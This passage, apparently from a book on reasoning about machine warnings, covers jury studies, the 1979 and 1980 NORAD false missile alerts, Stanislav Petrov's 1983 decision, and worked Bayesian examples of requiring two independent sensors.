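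Researchers in Arizona studied 50 real civil trials and recorded the juries' deliberations. Jurors asked expert witnesses 257 questions. Only about 6% were about the experts' credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. In the jury room, jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

A jury that relies on its best-informed member has some of the same weaknesses as a group that relies on one machine. It does well if she is right, but it may miss what the others would have noticed. Jurors also can't learn from discussion what none of them knows. Hans describes a trial over the lung disease asbestosis in which the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called no witness to explain that the course of the disease varies, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become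 as ill as the worst affected.

An opposing expert might have filled that gap, but hearing from one does not always improve a jury's judgment. In one mock trial, a second expert made people more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the first expert's research was good. In another, the defence's expert successfully countered fingerprint evidence by disputing the comparison made in that case. Testimony about error rates in fingerprinting was less effective, although jurors need those rates to judge how strong a match is as evidence.

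Hans reports that requiring unanimity makes deliberation more rigorous. The rule that deadlocked the five owners might therefore also make them share more information before voting. If what they learn changes their estimates of the detector's reliability, some of the disagreement may disappear, but any disagreement about costs will remain.

### Missiles on the screen

Military officers have had to resolve doubts about a machine's warning within minutes. On 9 November 1979, computer screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a warning of a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, which left without the president. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning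 system by mistake.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. When officers called NORAD, its sensors showed no sign of an attack. A similar false warning followed three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

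In both years, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens. The command posts could not confirm one another's warnings because they all received them from NORAD's computers. The officers found the error by going back to the sensors. In June 1980, different command posts also showed different numbers of missiles, which was a useful clue because a real attack would not explain the difference.

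On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He could not check the reports against radar in time, because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

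Invented figures can illustrate this reasoning. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and a satellite warning was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The warning would raise the probability of an attack to about 9%. Suppose also that 2% of attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of false alarms would show so few. Taking the number of missiles into account would then lower the probability to about 0.4%.

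A colleague who accepted all of this but put the initial chance at 1 in 100 would have ended up at about 29%. That initial estimate was not absurd, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month and some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. The two officers would have disagreed only about the initial chance, and would have had no time to collect more evidence.

Petrov later called his decision a fifty-fifty guess. If so, he reported a false alarm while thinking an attack was about as likely. That can still be reasonable if a mistaken report of an attack might start a nuclear war. Much of what outsiders know about his reasoning comes from his own later account. The outcome also does not prove that officers should generally overrule their instruments.

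### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

American warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Radars on the ground detect radio waves that bounce off the missile later in its flight. Sunlight on clouds may cause a false warning from a satellite but will not cause one from a radar. In 1960, the rising moon set off a false warning at an American radar in Greenland, but it would not have registered as a rocket's exhaust on a satellite.

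Suppose each sensor detects 95% of attacks, gives a false warning on 1% of checks, and makes errors independently of the other.

| Officers report an attack if | Real attacks they report | False reports per 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite detects one | 95% | 100 |
| Either sensor detects one | 99.75% | 199 |
| Both sensors detect one | 90.25% | 1 |

Requiring both sensors removes 99% of the false reports that the satellite alone would cause, but it raises the share of attacks that officers miss from 5% to almost 10%.

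Two sensors protect against a mistake like the one in 1979 only if officers can get each sensor's data by a separate route. If both sensors' data pass through one computer, a single fault can make it look as if both have detected an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backup systems can share a weakness, and that people may take less care when they know somebody else is also responsible.

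The rule does the most harm when a real attack appears on only one sensor. An attacker might have disabled the satellites or destroyed a radar, or the missile might approach from a direction that no radar covers. Even if both sensors work, waiting for the radar's confirmation uses up much of the time that leaders have to respond. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a radar may not detect it for the first ten minutes or more.

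How officers should interpret a silent radar depends on when they look. With the figures above, if the missile should already be in view, silence divides the odds of an attack by about 20. Before then, the radar would be silent whether or not a missile was coming, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Similarly, a doctor who finds no signs of sepsis several hours before they could appear should not consider sepsis any less likely.

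No country has attacked another with long-range nuclear missiles, so these warning systems have given false alarms but have never detected a real attack. Officers therefore can't learn from experience how often they would miss an attack if they required both sensors to detect it. But a country can make this requirement less dangerous by preparing to survive a missed attack. If some of its missiles are on submarines that an attacker can't find, its leaders can still retaliate after the first explosions, so they can wait for direct evidence instead of acting on a warning.
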